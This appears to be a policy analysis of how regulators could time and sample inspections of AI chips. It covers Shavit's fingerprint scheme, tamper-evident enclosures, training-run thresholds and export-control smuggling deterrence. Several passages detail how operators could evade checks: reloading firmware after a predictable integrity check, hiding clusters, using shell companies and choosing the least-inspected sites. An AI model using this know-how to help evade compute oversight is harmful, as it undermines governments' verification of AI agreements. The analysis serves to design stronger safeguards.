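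When both aims matter, the best policy combines fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the firm receives no visits for a fixed period, called a "holiday". When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others into a pool, from which it picks firms at random at a constant rate.

Both aims apply to chips. Seals crack with age and sensors fail without anyone tampering, and a regulator can find such faults by checking on a regular schedule. Deterring deliberate tampering calls for random visits, at least if the tampering is reversible, and in that case the inspection holiday would be a mistake. The holiday works in the model because a firm's neglect tends to affect its quality long afterwards, so a later inspection can still reveal it. A chip operator that can restore its firmware in an hour could tamper during a three-month holiday and remove the evidence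 before the next inspection.

The penalty in the model is a loss of reputation, which would suit a cloud company whose customers check whether its chips are certified but fits a smuggler or a government badly. Varas and colleagues expect that direct monetary incentives and other punishments would favour fixed inspections, because the timing of inspections would then have to provide less of the deterrence. A chip regulator with large fines and permanent evidence of tampering may therefore have little need for surprise inspections.

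Very tight budgets also favour predictability. Varas and colleagues report that Edward Lazear concluded in 2006 that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. Suppose an operator can gain from tampering within a month and leave no trace, and that a 20 percent chance of a visit that month is enough to deter it. An inspector with the budget for one visit a year who spreads it evenly has only an 8 percent chance of visiting in any month, which is too low to deter tampering. If the inspector instead announces a 20 percent chance of a visit in each of the first five months and none afterwards, it still makes one visit a year on average, but the operator complies for five months.

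Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, summarise another model, in which a project can end in a public success or a public failure. Random inspections are best when the worker's job is to prevent a breakdown, and fixed ones are best when it is to achieve a breakthrough, because hidden slacking changes how long the project is likely to last. If slacking risks a breakdown, the project may end before a distant inspection date, so that date is a weak threat. Random timing helps because some visits come early. If slacking delays a breakthrough, the project lasts longer, and the worker can expect to face the inspector on the scheduled day.

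Leaving a safeguard alone is closer to preventing a breakdown, since complying does not bring the inspections to a successful end. But tampering can end the game in the operator's favour. Suppose an operator uses altered chips for a forbidden training run, and the sanction no longer matters once the run is finished. The run takes six months on average and has the same chance of finishing on each day it is still going. If the operator starts just after a fixed yearly visit, the chance that the run is still going at the next visit is e^(−2), or 14 percent. With random visits at the same average rate, the chance that the inspector arrives before the run ends is 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. Only the random visits exceed the 20 percent threshold.

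### Inspectors who might skip a visit

The arguments for random inspections rely on the assumption that the inspector keeps to its announced rate. Achim and Knoepfle drop this assumption and reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a regulator wants a firm to stay compliant and report any breach. The firm's hidden effort affects whether it complies, and compliance tends to persist. The regulator can inspect at a cost and impose fines, but it cannot commit to an inspection policy.

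The cheapest arrangement that works is a fixed cycle of inspections. Since the firm complies and reports truthfully, the regulator already knows what each inspection will find, and it inspects only because the firm would stop complying if it saw an inspection missed. With fixed dates, the firm notices a missed inspection immediately. With random dates, it can't tell whether a month without an inspection is due to chance or to the regulator saving money. Because the regulator could skip inspections unnoticed, the firm has no reason to trust the announced rate.

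Random inspections would cost the regulator less if it could commit to them. As compliance becomes shorter-lived, the cost of fixed inspections rises without limit because the regulator has to visit ever more often, while random inspections with commitment become cheaper. An inspector therefore most needs a way to bind itself when tampering is reversible. One way is the public random draw discussed in connection with Maschler's model. Achim and Knoepfle similarly suggest having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or having the regulator select firms by sampling and keep public, verifiable records.

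Their model also covers accidental breaches. A firm that reports one pays a lump sum, then a continuing fine until it complies again, and is not inspected in the meantime. The lump sum is smaller if the firm reports early. Without this discount, a firm that knew the date of the next inspection would be tempted to keep quiet and try to fix the problem before then. A data centre that discovered a cracked enclosure in March, with a visit due in September, would face the same temptation. A regulator that uses fixed dates would therefore have to offer better terms for prompt reporting.

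In the model, the regulator keeps inspecting because it would lose more from a breakdown of the relationship than from the inspections. This assumption fits chips poorly. A national regulator that licenses chip owners probably would lose more from a breakdown, but an agency that faces budget cuts and will not bear the consequences of undetected tampering may not, and even a fixed schedule would not make it keep inspecting.

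### Evidence from nursing homes and restaurants

No one has measured how chip operators respond to the timing of inspections, but researchers have studied other inspected businesses. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) used administrative records on staffing, care and health outcomes in US nursing homes, where inspectors normally arrive unannounced but often on a predictable schedule. The homes reduced their effort after an inspection, when another was unlikely, and increased it as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern.

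The researchers then used these results to estimate a model of how homes would respond to other inspection policies. In the model, unpredictable timing could increase homes' effort as much as 12 percent more inspections would, while inspectors would learn almost as much about quality as before. For an agency that makes 100 visits a year, that is equivalent to 12 extra visits. Nobody has tried this policy, and the estimated gain is much smaller than the difference between catching no reversible tampering and catching 22 percent of it.

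Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared inspection results for the same businesses with and without warning. Los Angeles County inspects food businesses without notice, but many of them share a building, such as a hotel or a food court. When an inspector checks several on the same day, all but the first can anticipate their inspection. Makofske analysed 9,545 inspections between October 2015 and March 2018 at 1,913 establishments that had been inspected both as the only one in their building that day and as one of several. He compared each establishment's results under the two conditions.

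On days with only one inspection, inspectors found 7.75 percent more violations (0.28 more, on an average of 3.59 per inspection) and 16.3 percent more of the most serious ones. The estimate for serious violations is much less certain because they are rare, and its margin of error runs from about 2 to about 30 percent. Makofske considers his estimates a lower bound, since the first business inspected on a shared day has no warning either. He also checked whether businesses were more likely to be inspected alone after a bad result, which would have distorted the comparison, but allowing for earlier scores made little difference. However, an inspector with only one kitchen to check might look more closely, and the comparison cannot rule that out.

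Kitchens that were warned still showed about 93 percent of the violations that a surprise visit would find. This may be because many kitchen violations come from carelessness or are hard to fix in an hour. An operator who alters chips on purpose has a plan for hiding it and probably makes better use of a warning. If so, the two studies understate the value of surprise against reversible tampering. They provide little information about tampering that leaves permanent evidence, because staffing levels and dirty counters can both change within days.

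### Random visits with a maximum gap

An inspector often will not know which of the two kinds of tampering to expect. It can guard against both by visiting at random but capping the time between visits. The table compares three policies, each averaging two visits a year, against an operator who starts tampering just after a visit.

| Policy | Catches tampering undone after 3 months | Finds permanent marks within 6 months | Finds permanent marks within 12 months |
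|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, every 6 months | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random visits at a constant rate | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Random visits, at most 12 months apart | 33% | 55% | 100% |

The third policy gives up six percentage points against reversible tampering but guarantees that no broken enclosure goes unnoticed for more than a year. Its random visits are slightly less frequent, at 1.6 a year, to offset the visits that the guarantee requires. A shorter maximum gap between visits would bring the results closer to those of the fixed schedule, and at six months the two policies would be identical.

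A guaranteed maximum gap between inspections also helps the inspector commit to its schedule. If the maximum is a year, an operator who has gone 18 months without an inspection knows that the inspector has broken its promise. The inspector could still skip some of the random visits unnoticed unless the draws were public.

### How surprise leaks

A random date deters only if the operator does not learn it in time to hide the tampering. Avenhaus and Krieger cite a 2001 paper on routine nuclear inspections in which Sanborn writes that random visits are intuitively appealing but difficult to arrange and burdensome for operators. A plant that may receive inspectors on any day must always have staff ready to escort them.

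The amount of notice an inspector can safely give depends on how quickly the operator can undo the tampering. Reinstalling firmware might take minutes, so an hour's delay at the gate is enough to hide the change. Bringing 100 chips back from a building in another country could take days, so 24 hours' notice would not be a serious problem. The operator cannot repair a broken enclosure however much notice it gets, but it could substitute spare chips if it has them. An agreement could therefore allow a day's notice for examining enclosures and counting chips, and rely on remote checks for firmware.

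Leaks reduce the effective number of visits. With one random visit a year and tampering that lasts three months, the operator has a 22 percent chance of being caught. If it learns of half the visits in time, the chance falls to 12 percent. The chance is below the 20 percent threshold whenever more than about one visit in nine leaks.

A foreign inspector may need a visa, which can alert the operator to a visit because the government that issues it may own the chips or be close to the firm that does. Long-term visas for a pool of inspectors would remove that signal, because they would show only who might come. Flights and hotel bookings also give warning, especially near a remote data centre. Inspectors could hide their real trips among others that end without an inspection, though they would have to pay for those too. Inspectors who live near the sites need neither visas nor flights, but staff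 at the data centres may get to know them.

Combining visits to save on travel can also give sites advance warning. An inspector who flies to a region will want to visit several data centres on the same trip, just as Los Angeles inspectors check a whole food court in one day. The first visit is a surprise, but the other sites may hear about it within hours, particularly if one company runs them all. If the inspector always starts with the largest site, the smaller ones are never truly surprised. Choosing the order at random gives each site an equal chance of being first. Sending a small team to every site at the same time avoids the problem, but the teams may then be too small to examine enough chips.

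Access rules can undo efforts to keep inspection dates secret. If inspectors need two days to get through security, as in the earlier example of two data centres, the operator gets two days' notice of every surprise visit. Standing clearance would preserve the surprise and save time.

Remote checks need no visas, travel or gate access, but their timing still matters. If the daily integrity check in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service came at a known hour, an operator could load altered firmware just afterwards, use it for eight hours and restore the original before the next check. Checks at random times would catch this 28 percent of the time if they averaged one a day and 86 percent of the time if they averaged six, provided they can recognise the altered firmware.

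## 2023–2025: carrying the inspection model over to AI chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first full set of numbers for random inspection of AI chips. Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify that nobody had used many AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules, and he took the IAEA as a precedent.

### Shavit's inspections

In Shavit's plan, the firmware would interrupt each chip at random moments and save a short digital fingerprint of the neural-network weights in its memory. The operator would keep the weights themselves, along with the training data and settings. An inspector who found a fingerprint could demand the matching record and re-run short stretches of the training on a cluster both sides trust. Shavit left checking these records as an open problem, because researchers had already found ways to fake earlier versions.

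Chips could report their fingerprints remotely, and Shavit thought this might deter most operators. But a skilled operator with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's security, so inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips by hand. They would check the serial number to confirm that the operator still has the chip, read the saved fingerprints, and then look for physical tampering with the logging mechanism. Operators who don't want inspectors in their buildings could remove the storage drives and ship the servers to a neutral site.

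The number of chips to examine follows from the sampling formula already used for nuclear material. Suppose an operator holds C chips and uses d of them for a forbidden run, and a chip used in the run has a probability w of holding a fingerprint from it. Each chip drawn then has a chance of w × d/C of exposing the run, and the number of draws needed for a detection probability p is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − w × d/C).

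One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. On H100s at full speed, this takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 30 days on 3,800 chips. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, the chance w that a chip saves at least one during the run is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent. An inspector facing an operator with 100,000 chips must examine about 63 chips every 30 days for a 90 percent chance of detection. The table gives Shavit's yearly totals for this and other runs.

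| Size of the run (operations) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 (projected) | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 (projected) | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide scheme would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching the third run in the table would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but that total no longer seems far off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023 alone.

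An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer. One that uses a tenth of the chips is harder to catch in any one month, but the inspector has ten months to catch it. In the example, the detection probability stays above 89 percent however long the run lasts. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. Several operators could still evade the scheme by each contributing a few chips to a shared run. Shavit's remedy is to sample their chips as if they all belonged to one operator, which is practical only for the largest runs.

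### Translating the terms

Shavit's scheme uses most of the vocabulary of an inspection game, but not the payoffs.

| Term | Shavit's version |
|---|---|
| Operator | A company or government that trains models (the "Prover") |
| Inspector | A regulator, rival state or international body (the "Verifier") |
| Violation | A large training run that breaks the rules |
| Goal quantity | The chips needed for a run of at least twice the permitted size |
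| Detection probability | 90 percent |
| Response window | 30 days after the run ends |
| Sensitivity | 95 percent for fingerprints; detection of tampering assumed |
| Gain and sanction | No estimate |

The goal quantity is twice the limit because a fingerprint saved before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation; the operator might have stopped there. The response window suits a government that wants to punish violations but not one that wants to prevent them, because once the run has ended, the operator can copy the finished model without anyone noticing. For prevention, Shavit proposes targeting a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling continuously, which requires more inspections.

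The 90 percent target is an assurance standard. Shavit assumes an operator who will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply, but he doesn't estimate what such an operator would gain or lose. To deter the hypothetical operator with a deterrence threshold of 20 percent, the inspector in his example would need to check only about 6 chips every 30 days instead of 63.

### What later papers kept and changed

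Later proposals kept the random samples and the list of chips, but relied less on the chips' own records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version that governments could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the declared chips and install cameras to make sure none leaves. They could then confirm where the chips are, but not what they compute.

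*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more doubtful about built-in security. It reports that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for secure computation. It therefore adds devices outside the chips, such as taps on the network cables and power sensors, as well as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Because an operator could also tamper with a network tap, the proposal puts these devices in tamper-evident enclosures and has inspectors routinely check a random sample. The sampling problem then applies to the monitors instead of the chips.

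Shavit used inspections to back up the chips' records. Ansari's 2026 argument for tamper evidence gives them a larger role, because it depends on them to make hardware acceptable in a treaty even though a state can defeat it.

### How many altered chips matter

The IAEA could base its significant quantity on the amount of material in one bomb. A forbidden training run doesn't require a fixed number of chips, because 1,000 chips running for 10 days do as much computation as 100 chips running for 100 days. The goal quantity for a limit on computation is therefore a number of chip-days, and the inspector must choose a time period to convert it into a number of chips.

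The table shows how many H100s would have to run at full speed to reach two legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so they would need more chips.

| Operations | Chips for 30 days | Chips for 90 days | Chips for a year |
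|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,860 | 1,290 | 317 |
| 10^26 | 38,600 | 12,900 | 3,170 |

For an operator with 10,000 chips, a 90 percent chance of detecting the smaller run takes about 6 checks if the run lasts 30 days, 18 if it lasts 90 days and 73 if it lasts a year. The rate is about the same in each case, so the inspector doesn't need to know which duration the operator would choose.

The goal of 100 altered chips used in earlier examples is much stricter, since 100 H100s would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The 100-chip goal suits a rule on location, where reselling 100 chips to a forbidden buyer is a violation whatever they compute. A scheme with several safeguards needs a separate goal for each.

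*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets its detection goal at thousands of chips running for several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. It acknowledges that a dangerous model might do harm at a smaller scale. Faster chips also make detection harder. If chips become three times as fast, a third as many can complete the same run, and the inspector must examine three times as many chips as before to find them. Better algorithms have a similar effect, because a developer can reach the same capability with less computation.

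### Listing chips and examining them

An inspector needs a complete list of chips to sample them at random. Shavit proposed a directory that links each chip's unique number to its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with small enough features, so monitors could count each plant's output and follow the chips through packaging to the first buyer. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report sales and damaged chips, and an unusually large loss would trigger an investigation.

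The inspector then draws numbers from the directory and asks each owner to produce those chips. If an operator has secretly sold 100 of its 10,000 chips, a random sample of 228 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the sold chips, which the operator can't produce. A missing chip is much easier to recognise than an altered one, as long as nobody can forge the numbers.

When the operator does produce the chip, the inspector can look at several kinds of evidence.

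| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The operator still has this chip | Whether the safeguard works |
| Enclosure or seal | Somebody opened it | What they did inside, and any change made through software |
| Attestation, a signed report from the chip | Which firmware the chip was running | Whether the signing key is still secret |
| Laboratory examination | Whether the circuits match the approved design | Flaws in the design itself |

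The inspector can check the first three on site. For the fourth, a laboratory may have to strip a chip layer by layer, destroying it, and compare images of its circuits with the design. At about $30,000 per H100, testing 30 chips this way would cost $900,000 in hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing a scanned chip with its design among the problems that still need research.

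### What is known about sensitivity

Shavit's formula includes the chance that a chip used in the run holds no fingerprint, but not the chance that an inspector overlooks tampering. He reasoned that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if manufacturers add tamper-evident packaging. This is plausible, but he didn't test it.

If the examination detects only 80 percent of altered chips, his 771 inspections a year rise to 964. At 30 percent they rise to 2,570, and the worldwide scheme needs about 770 inspectors instead of 232. These figures assume that misses are independent.

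In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) caution that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. They suggest combining several kinds of protection. Their argument depends on scale, so it is more reassuring about tampering with 3,000 chips than with 30.

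Ansari reports that remote monitoring software can identify AI training from power and network measurements with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative cloud data centres. But researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power consumption. Accuracy measured on cooperative users can't be used as the test's sensitivity in an inspection game, where the operator chooses its behaviour to defeat the test.

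Blind trials could supply the missing figure for sensitivity. One team would alter some chips, and inspectors would examine them mixed with intact ones, without knowing which were which. If the inspectors found all of 14 altered chips, they could be 95 percent confident of detecting at least 80 percent of altered chips, though only for the methods the first team had used. Measuring false alarms would take far more chips. The earlier example, with 228 checks and a 5 percent limit on the chance of any false alarm, needed an examination that wrongly flags at most one intact chip in 4,400. Showing that with the same confidence would require examining about 13,000 intact chips with no false alarms.

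### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures

Petrie and Aarne compare two kinds of enclosure for a chip and its guarantee processor. One is only tamper-evident, while the other, which they call tamper-responsive, disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the safeguard.

Tamper-evident enclosures are probably faster and simpler to build, because they need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Designers could borrow the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use, and data centres usually have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne think these enclosures are enough to verify what an operator has done with its chips. They want tamper-responsive enclosures for promises about what an operator will do in future, since an operator could otherwise break the enclosure openly and carry on using the chip.

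A tamper-evident enclosure needs inspections because the operator faces no penalty for a broken seal until somebody sees it, and without inspections the probability of detection is zero no matter how good the seal is.

A tamper-responsive enclosure works differently. It reduces the gain from tampering, and it can do so even if no inspector ever comes. Suppose that an altered chip is worth $100,000 to the operator, as in the resale example, and that the operator loses a $30,000 chip whenever the enclosure responds in time. If the enclosure does so with probability e, tampering with one chip brings an expected gain of

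(1 − e) × 100,000 − e × 30,000,

which is zero when e is 77 percent. An enclosure that succeeds more often than that would make this kind of tampering unprofitable without any inspections. But an operator might ruin several chips while learning how to avoid the response, and then alter the rest safely. Inspections would still be needed to catch an operator who had learned this. The calculation also fails for a forbidden training run worth far more than the chips.

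It isn't clear how well such enclosures would work on AI chips. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but it isn't known whether they would withstand an attack by a state. They also protect components that produce much less heat than an AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a design between the two. The chip derives a secret key from physical properties of the enclosure, such as the electrical behaviour of a mesh in its walls. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key. The chip can then no longer sign its reports, and the inspector learns of the damage remotely from the missing signature. The design needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also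 has active sensors.

Designers can enclose a single chip, a tray of several chips or a whole rack. Larger enclosures reduce the number of seals by more than they reduce the inspectors' work. If each enclosure holds eight chips, an operator can put 100 altered chips into 13 of its 1,250 enclosures. The inspector must then check 203 enclosures for a 90 percent chance of detection, compared with 228 chips if each were sealed individually. Repairing one chip would also mean opening an enclosure that protects seven others.

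### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Chips that train one model together need fast connections, so an operator would probably put its altered chips in the same hall. This makes no difference if the inspector draws chips from the full list, but it matters a great deal if the inspector saves time by examining only some of the halls. Suppose 10,000 chips stand in ten equal halls, one hall contains 100 altered chips, and the inspector examines 228 chips.

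| How the inspector chooses 228 chips | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| From one hall chosen at random | 10% |
| From five halls chosen at random | 50% |
| From the whole list | 90% |

Grouping can help the inspector after the first discovery, because the neighbours of an altered chip are the obvious ones to examine next.

Missing plutonium stays missing unless somebody puts it back, but a change made to a chip through software may leave nothing for an inspector to see. Shavit's fingerprints create lasting evidence of what a chip was doing. The chip records them at random times for an inspector to find later, so each one works like a brief random inspection. If a chip records one every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of recording a forbidden run within 30 days, 50 percent within a week and 10 percent within a day. Catching shorter violations requires more frequent fingerprints,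 and each one briefly stops the chip and may hold up all the others working with it. The fingerprints are useful only if the operator can't replace the firmware that makes them, so inspectors still have to check the hardware that prevents its replacement.

The third difference concerns unlisted chips. When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places no government could trace. He thought these chips would set a lower limit on the size of training run that inspectors could reliably detect. A group of 1,000 unlisted H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 116 days, and 10,000 could do it in less than 12. Shavit also expected to exempt some listed chips from inspection for uses such as climate modelling, until someone found a reliable way to distinguish those uses from AI training.

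*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, partly because new chips should be easier to account for than new uranium, which many countries can mine. It also recommends this because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. If sites of about 5,000 chips could work together, an inspector who exempted each one as too small to train a large model could miss the whole training run.

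### The least-watched route

An operator can break a rule on training without tampering with the chips that inspectors examine most carefully. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies four routes. An operator can declare a forbidden run and hope nobody spots the problem, give a false account of a declared run, do undeclared work on declared chips, or use chips in a cluster it never declared. An operator trying to avoid detection will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the regime's chance of catching a violation is about its chance of catching one on that route.

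The table applies this to the hypothetical operator, who gains 10 if undetected and loses 40 if caught. The detection probabilities are invented.

| Route | Detection probability | Operator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a forbidden run openly | 90% | −35 |
| Giving a false account of a run | 60% | −20 |
| Undeclared work on declared chips, after tampering | 40% | −10 |
| A hidden cluster | 10% | +5 |

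The operator builds a hidden cluster, and more checks on declared chips would not deter it. If a whistleblower programme adds an independent 15 percent chance of exposing the cluster, the chance of detection on that route rises from 10 percent to 23.5 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and no route is profitable. An agency that measures its success by the number of chips it examines would probably spend the money on more checks instead.

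The paper acknowledges exceptions to the rule. Routes can differ in cost, and if hiding a cluster cost the operator 6 units, its expected gain of 5 would become a loss of 1 even with only a 10 percent chance of detection. An operator might also spread the violation across the routes, keeping each part below the size that inspectors look for. To prevent this, the paper halves the threshold each time it splits a goal in two. Each of the four routes then gets a quarter of the overall limit, so an operator who stays under every threshold can't exceed the total, but inspectors have to look for violations a quarter of the size.

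### Is there a calibrated game for tampering?

None of the work below calibrates an inspection game for tampering, which would mean using evidence to set the operator's gain, the sanction, and the sensitivity and cost of an inspection. Shavit gives a sample size and a rough workload for inspectors, but no payoffs or measured sensitivity. Ansari draws on a game-theoretic analysis by RAND for signals that distinguish AI work from other computing and for identity checks on cloud customers. These help a cloud company recognise what a customer is doing, but don't show whether a chip's owner has altered it. Proposed inspection rates for exported chips mainly concern chips that go missing.

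The missing numbers greatly affect how many chips the inspector must check. For the operator with 10,000 chips, a sanction of 40 and a goal of 100 altered chips, about 12 checks are a sufficient deterrent if its gain is 5 and the examination recognises 95 percent of altered chips. If its gain is 40 and the examination recognises 30 percent, the inspector needs about 230 checks, even if misses are independent.

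## 2023–2026: deterring firms and smugglers

Export control is the best-documented case for applying the deterrence threshold to firms. In October 2022 the United States greatly expanded licence requirements for exporting advanced AI chips, above all to China, and smugglers have since moved chips there through third countries. Researchers and prosecutors have published rough figures for smugglers' margins, penalties and inspection costs, but no such figures exist for tampering.

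The figures concern diverted chips, which are missing from where they should be. An inspector can notice a missing chip far more easily than an altered one, so deterring tampering would require at least the inspection rates proposed for export control.

### What a smuggler can gain and lose

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts resale prices for smuggled chips at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The smuggler's markup is therefore up to 50 to 100 percent, before the cost of freight, false papers and middlemen.

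For large transactions, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the goods. If the purchase price of the chips is 1 and the margin is 50 percent, the gain G is 0.5. A firm that loses the chips and pays the maximum fine faces a sanction S of 1 + 2 = 3, which gives a threshold of 0.5 / 3.5, or 14 percent. A shell company, which has no business or assets of its own, can lose only the chips, so its sanction is 1 and its threshold is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33 percent.

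| Operator when caught | Threshold at a 50% margin | Threshold at a 100% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that loses the chips and pays twice their value | 14% | 25% |
| Firm that loses the chips and pays half their value | 25% | 40% |
| Shell company that loses only the chips | 33% | 50% |
| Shell company that has already sold the chips and moved the money | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |

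In the last row, the company keeps its gain whether or not anyone discovers what it did.

Shell companies appear in several recent prosecutions. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a review of the cases by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after the licence requirement began. Prosecutors say it shipped chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia until July 2025, almost three years after its founding. They accuse another group of buying chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, and of receiving nearly $4 million from China. If the Chinese buyers paid in advance, a front company like this would not be risking its own money.

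Abandoning a shell company does not protect a smuggler from prison. For a smuggler who stands to gain $5 million and considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $50 million, the threshold is 9 percent, but only if the police can arrest the smuggler.

It would also help to make every buyer leave a deposit equal to the price of the chips with the seller until an inspector had seen them installed. A shell company caught with the chips would then lose 2 instead of 1, and its threshold would fall to 20 percent. One that had already sold the chips and moved the money would still forfeit the deposit, for a net loss of 0.5 and a threshold of 50 percent. Deposits of this size would be a heavy burden on honest buyers, who would have to find twice the money.

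### From sampling chips to visiting sites

The first proposals for inspecting exported AI chips relied on random sampling. Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, suggested that sellers register each controlled chip with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Officials would check that a small random sample of the chips were still with their registered owners. They estimated that 5,000 inspections a year, costing less than $5 million, would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling thousands of chips.

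Three months later, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the calculation. It uses the same sampling formula as Shavit's plan but leaves out the fingerprints. If 10,000 of a million chips are missing, BIS needs 229 random checks for a 90 percent chance of discovering that at least one is gone. CNAS wanted this assurance for every six-month period and rounded the yearly number of checks to one chip in 2,000, or about 500 inspections for a million chips.

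Every two weeks, BIS would draw chips from the register and tell their owners to mail them to the nearest of 30 US commercial offices. The deadline would be too short for an owner to fetch a chip from China unnoticed. Staff would check each chip's identity against the register, photograph the chip to look for signs of tampering, and return it within a day or two. CNAS put the cost of each inspection at $200 and the fixed costs at about $10.8 million a year, mostly for 33 staff.

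The method can reveal large losses but is poor at deterring any one smuggler. CNAS wanted to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, but 229 checks would have only a 20 percent chance of detecting a loss of 1,000 chips and a 2 percent chance of detecting a loss of 100. A 20 percent risk would deter a firm that expects the maximum fine, but not a shell company. CNAS also estimated that about 5 percent of A100s, an older NVIDIA processor, fail each year in intensive use. An owner of 10,000 would therefore expect about 500 failures a year, and could also report 40 smuggled chips as broken without standing out, unless it had to hand in the broken chips.

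Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* describes a later plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank. Importers of AI chips would have to hire a private auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would visit data centres at random, check the number of servers against the records and examine a few servers more closely. IAPS estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, provided that auditors visit larger sites more often. It puts the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of their purchase price.

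A simple model reproduces these figures. Seventy inspections a month is 420 in six months. If visits come at random, a site that averages three over that period has a 95 percent chance (1 − e^(−3)) of receiving at least one. So 420 visits could cover 140 such sites, averaging about 7,100 chips each. The budget is roughly $3,000 per visit, and the percentage implies a price of $50,000 per chip.

A visit costs more than mailing in a chip but covers far more chips, because the auditor can count every chip on the site. An auditor sampling at random would have to examine 950,000 of the million chips for a 95 percent chance of noticing that one particular chip was missing.

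### The least-inspected site

The 95 percent figure applies to a chip chosen at random, but a smuggler chooses the site. IAPS says larger sites should receive more visits but does not say how many more. Suppose visits are proportional to the number of chips at a site, and a million chips are spread across 235 data centres of three sizes. These sizes are invented, but they give the 95 percent average that IAPS aims for.

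| Chips at the site | Number of sites | Expected visits in six months | Chance of a visit within six months | Chance of a visit within one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 | 4.2 | 98.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.42 | 34% | 7% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.042 | 4% | 0.7% |

A shell company with 100 chips has a 4 percent chance of a visit from an auditor, far below the 33 percent needed to deter it. If it can take delivery, resell the chips and disappear within a month, the chance falls below 1 percent. Even a company with 1,000 chips that did the same would face only a 7 percent chance.

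Visiting data centres in proportion to their size protects the most chips but deters poorly. A smuggler's gain and sanction both grow with the number of chips, so the deterrence threshold is the same for 100 chips as for 10,000. This approach also concentrates visits on the largest data centres, which probably belong to established firms with the most to lose and the lowest thresholds.

Spreading the same 420 visits equally over the 235 sites would give each site an 83 percent chance of a visit within six months. A smaller change, keeping the plan but guaranteeing every site a one-in-three chance, would take about 36 more visits in six months and raise the monthly total from 70 to 76. Meeting only the deterrence thresholds, 14 percent for the large sites and 33 percent for the rest, would take 71 visits in six months. That figure assumes a 50 percent margin, perfect sensitivity and operators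 who stay long enough to be caught. With a 100 percent margin, it would rise to 124.

Smugglers could respond by opening more small sites, which would lower each site's chance of being visited. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer as long as that part of the market stays small. Under such an exemption, a smuggler could collect 1,000 chips through 125 purchases that nobody would inspect.

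In Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases, two cases involving large buyers account for about nine tenths of the computing power allegedly diverted. Journalists and prosecutors may be more likely to notice large schemes, but an inspectorate that neglected large sites would still be taking a considerable risk.

### How often officials check now

BIS uses end-use checks to confirm that exported goods are with their declared buyers. It made about 1,000 in 2021 and, according to Grunewald, now makes about 1,500 a year, covering millions of controlled items of every kind. One officer is responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald thinks BIS makes very few routine checks of AI chips.

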